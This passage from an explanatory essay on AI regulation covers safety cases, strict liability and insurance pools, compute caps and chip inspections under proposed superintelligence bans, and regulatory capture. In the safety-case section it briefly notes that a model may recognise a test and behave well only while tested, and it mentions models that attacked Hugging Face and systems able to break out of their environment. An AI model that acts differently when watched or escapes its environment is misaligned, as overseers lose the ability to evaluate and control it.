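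The drug case is good evidence that the power to block a product can slow an industry when the company must first prove that the product should be allowed. It is weaker evidence that the same system would make AI safe. Drug reviewers can compare patients who took a drug with patients who didn't, and they don't have to worry, as AI evaluators do, that the product might recognise the test or change after approval. The rule on trials suits AI better than the rule on sales, because an AI model can cause harm before anyone has approved it, as the thalidomide samples did.

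### Making developers prove safety

A safety case would apply the post-1962 principle to AI. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use, and the regulator must accept it before the company can proceed. Britain has required safety cases for offshore oil platforms since an inquiry into the 1988 Piper Alpha disaster, which killed 167 people.

In *Safety Cases* (2024), Joshua Clymer and colleagues describe four arguments that an AI developer could make.

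1. The model is unable to cause a catastrophe.
2. Controls around the model would prevent one.
3. The model is trustworthy enough not to cause one, even if it could.
4. Other AI systems that have earned people's trust judge it to be safe.

Since the Hugging Face break-in, the first two have become harder to make for the most capable models. The third is difficult because a model that recognises it is being tested may behave well only during the test. The fourth requires first showing that some other AI system can be trusted.

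The burden of proof matters most when tests are inconclusive. In the earlier example, a pass on a weak test still left a 14% chance that the model was dangerous. Under American state law, the developer could release the model because nobody had shown that it was dangerous. If the law allowed at most a 1% chance of danger, the developer would have to find a better test or keep the model off the market. The drawback is that about six of every seven models the regulator held back after that weak test would have been safe.

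A regulator could also require a safety case before training, when there is no model to test. The developer would have to predict the new model's risks from smaller models and explain how it would contain them. The regulator could rely less on that prediction by approving training in stages and requiring new evidence each time the computation doubled. Going from 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ FLOP would take four approvals. If each took 60 days and training had to wait, the reviews would add 240 days. Unlike a 60-day review before release, these reviews would delay the development of more capable models.

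Safety cases can also become a formality. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The official review by Charles Haddon-Cave found that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors and had missed the danger, partly because the people who prepared it assumed from the start that the Nimrod was safe. An AI regulator would need specialists who could challenge a developer's argument, and they are already scarce.

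### Making developers pay for harm

Under strict liability, a developer pays for the harm its model causes, however careful it was. This doesn't require officials to predict which models are dangerous. In a negligence case, by contrast, a victim usually has to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care, which is difficult when experts disagree about what that means. Strict liability could apply to accidents in internal testing as well as to released products.

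Liability works poorly for harms larger than a company can pay for. Suppose a developer has $100 billion and runs a 1% yearly risk of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $10 billion a year, but the developer expects to pay only $1 billion of it. It would reject a $3 billion safeguard that removed the risk entirely, even though the safeguard would save society far more than it cost. Liability also could not be enforced after a disaster that killed everyone.

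Gabriel Weil, a law professor, proposes a partial remedy in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). When a small accident reveals a risk of a much larger one, courts would add punitive damages based on the share of the larger accident's damage that the developer could never pay. Suppose an accident did $10 million of damage but had a one-in-1,000 chance of doing $1 trillion. If the developer could pay only $100 billion, the court would add one-thousandth of the remaining $900 billion, or $900 million. This would give companies a strong reason to prevent near misses, but also to hide them. A jury would also have to estimate a probability that experts can't agree on.

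A law could also require developers to carry insurance, so that insurers would have a financial reason to inspect them. But insurers may refuse to cover a catastrophe, as they did with nuclear power. In 1957 Congress limited the liability of American reactor operators, who now share a pool of about $16 billion for accidents. The Fukushima disaster in Japan has cost well over $100 billion.

The pool does give each operator a reason to care about the others' safety, because they all pay when one has a serious accident. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, the companies set up their own inspection body, whose ratings can affect a plant's insurance costs. A similar pool for frontier developers would make each company help pay for its rivals' accidents, but it would also give the companies another reason to agree on rules that suit them.

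### Prohibiting superintelligence

Those who favour a ban on superintelligence, which usually means AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly all intellectual work, think the measures discussed so far would still let companies build something nobody can control. *A Narrow Path* (2024), by Andrea Miotti of ControlAI and three co-authors, proposes that governments prevent anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. It also proposes banning AI systems that improve other AI systems and systems that can break out of the environment they run in. A strict version of the last rule could have prohibited the models that attacked Hugging Face.

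A ban needs a measurable limit, and supporters disagree about where to set it. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, proposes capping training at 10²⁷ FLOP and limiting how fast a model may run. Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) set the cap at 10²⁴ FLOP in a draft treaty from the same year. That is a hundredth of California's reporting threshold, so it would stop companies from training new models at today's scale.

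If the computation needed for a given capability fell by a factor of three each year, a capability that needs 10²⁷ FLOP now would need only 10²⁴ in about six years. If the computation fell by a factor of ten each year, that would take three years. MIRI's draft therefore also restricts research into more efficient training, which would be much harder to police than data centres because a researcher can describe a new method in an email.

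Under the draft, the United States, China and other members would register their chips, and inspectors would monitor any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, an Nvidia chip released in 2022. At 40% of its peak speed, an H100 performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. Sixteen of them would need

10²⁴ ÷ (16 × 4 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 1.6 × 10⁸ seconds,

or about five years, to reach the cap. A cheat would therefore need many hidden clusters working together or one large one, which would use a noticeable amount of electricity. Inspectors could also ask a data centre to rerun part of a declared job and check that the results matched.

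Finding the chips would be the first problem. American officials are still trying to find out where some restricted chips went. On 23 November 2026, the Commerce Department put the Singapore-based company Megaspeed on a trade blacklist. Lau and colleagues report that Megaspeed had been accused of helping to supply China with advanced chips. A week before the blacklisting, the department had issued a rule to close a loophole that let Chinese developers rent restricted chips in other countries. A treaty would have one advantage over these export controls, because the countries hosting the chips would have agreed to let inspectors in.

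Inspections would be essential to an AI ban. The Soviet Union signed a ban on biological weapons in 1972 and then secretly ran an enormous weapons programme, which went uninspected because the treaty provided no inspectors. A similar violation of an AI ban could leave the most dangerous technology with the least trustworthy government. Monitoring would also be risky, because the officials who controlled the world's computing power could use that control against political opponents or commercial rivals.

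### Who would benefit from stronger rules

Companies often support rules that their smaller competitors will find harder to follow. The Center for Democracy and Technology's September overview, *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), includes industry leaders among those who want independent assessments. OpenAI has endorsed mandatory third-party reviews, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. This might mean that the audits are harmless to OpenAI, or that it would accept some burden if its rivals had to bear it too. Not all of the industry is enthusiastic, though, and the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported complaints about the "aggressive auditing regime" in the June draft.

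The cost of an audit is unlikely to exclude many competitors, because the FRONTIER Act's verifiers would assess only companies with billions in revenue. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from Rep. Obernolte's office, stresses that start-ups would avoid these duties. Waiting for a verifier could be a bigger problem. *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, by Amuse on X, describes a hypothetical market with only three qualified inspectors and a nine-month wait. Once the system was running, a company that grew past the thresholds would have 90 days to hire a verifier before it risked fines of up to $1 million a day, and its established rivals might already have booked every verifier. But the company could keep releasing models while it looked, so the shortage would do much less damage than under a licensing system that required approval before release.

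The regulator may also be open to influence. The FRONTIER Act would give the Commerce Department both the emergency power and the authority to license verifiers. House Democrats are already investigating whether Nvidia holdings associated with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's family influenced his decisions about Megaspeed, according to Lau and colleagues. A department spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure. Even if the inquiry finds nothing, a secretary who could halt one developer's work and leave its rivals alone would attract intense lobbying. A president could also use that power to reward friends or punish critics.

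The Trump administration's main objection is that heavy restrictions would make the United States less competitive (Rep. Lieu's office, *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI kill switch bill*). Trump's executive order of 2 June explicitly does not authorise compulsory licences or permits for new models. The objection is reasonable when a rule binds only American companies and delays them by more than their lead over foreign competitors. It is less convincing against verifiers who can't delay a release. The administration itself restricted Anthropic's models in June without waiting for Congress to create a procedure.

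Delay could also cause deaths. If an AI model could help find a cure a year sooner, everyone the cure would have saved in that time might die because of a needless year of review. The drug lag shows that such deaths do happen, and that they are easy to overlook because nobody knows which patients a missing drug would have saved. A regulator is more likely to be blamed for approving something harmful than for delaying something useful, so it will tend to be too cautious unless the law requires it to weigh both harms.

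### Waiting for proof

Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) that demanding proof of harm before acting is itself a policy choice. Development continues while a government waits, and the companies that hold most of the evidence decide how hard to look for more. Tobacco companies delayed regulation for decades by calling for further research.

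Casper and his co-authors list 15 measures that would help governments to find the evidence. They include:

- a government institute that studies AI risks;
- registration of models and reports on the computation used;
- risk assessments by developers and by independent outsiders;
- monitoring after release and reports of incidents;
- documents that courts and researchers can examine;
- protection for whistleblowers.

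The argument justifies these measures better than a ban. If the danger turns out to be small, a reporting rule will have wasted some money, but a ban could have delayed useful medicines for years. If the danger is large and irreversible, governments may never get conclusive evidence in time to act on it. Congress changed the drug law only after thousands of babies had been born with severe injuries. It still had time to act because most of the harm had happened abroad and doctors could stop prescribing the drug.

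The FRONTIER Act would adopt many of the 15 measures, but the forum post *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that its sponsors dropped the whistleblower protections that were in their earlier draft. The bill would let any member of the public report an incident confidentially to the Commerce Department, but it wouldn't protect an engineer whose employer found out and fired them.
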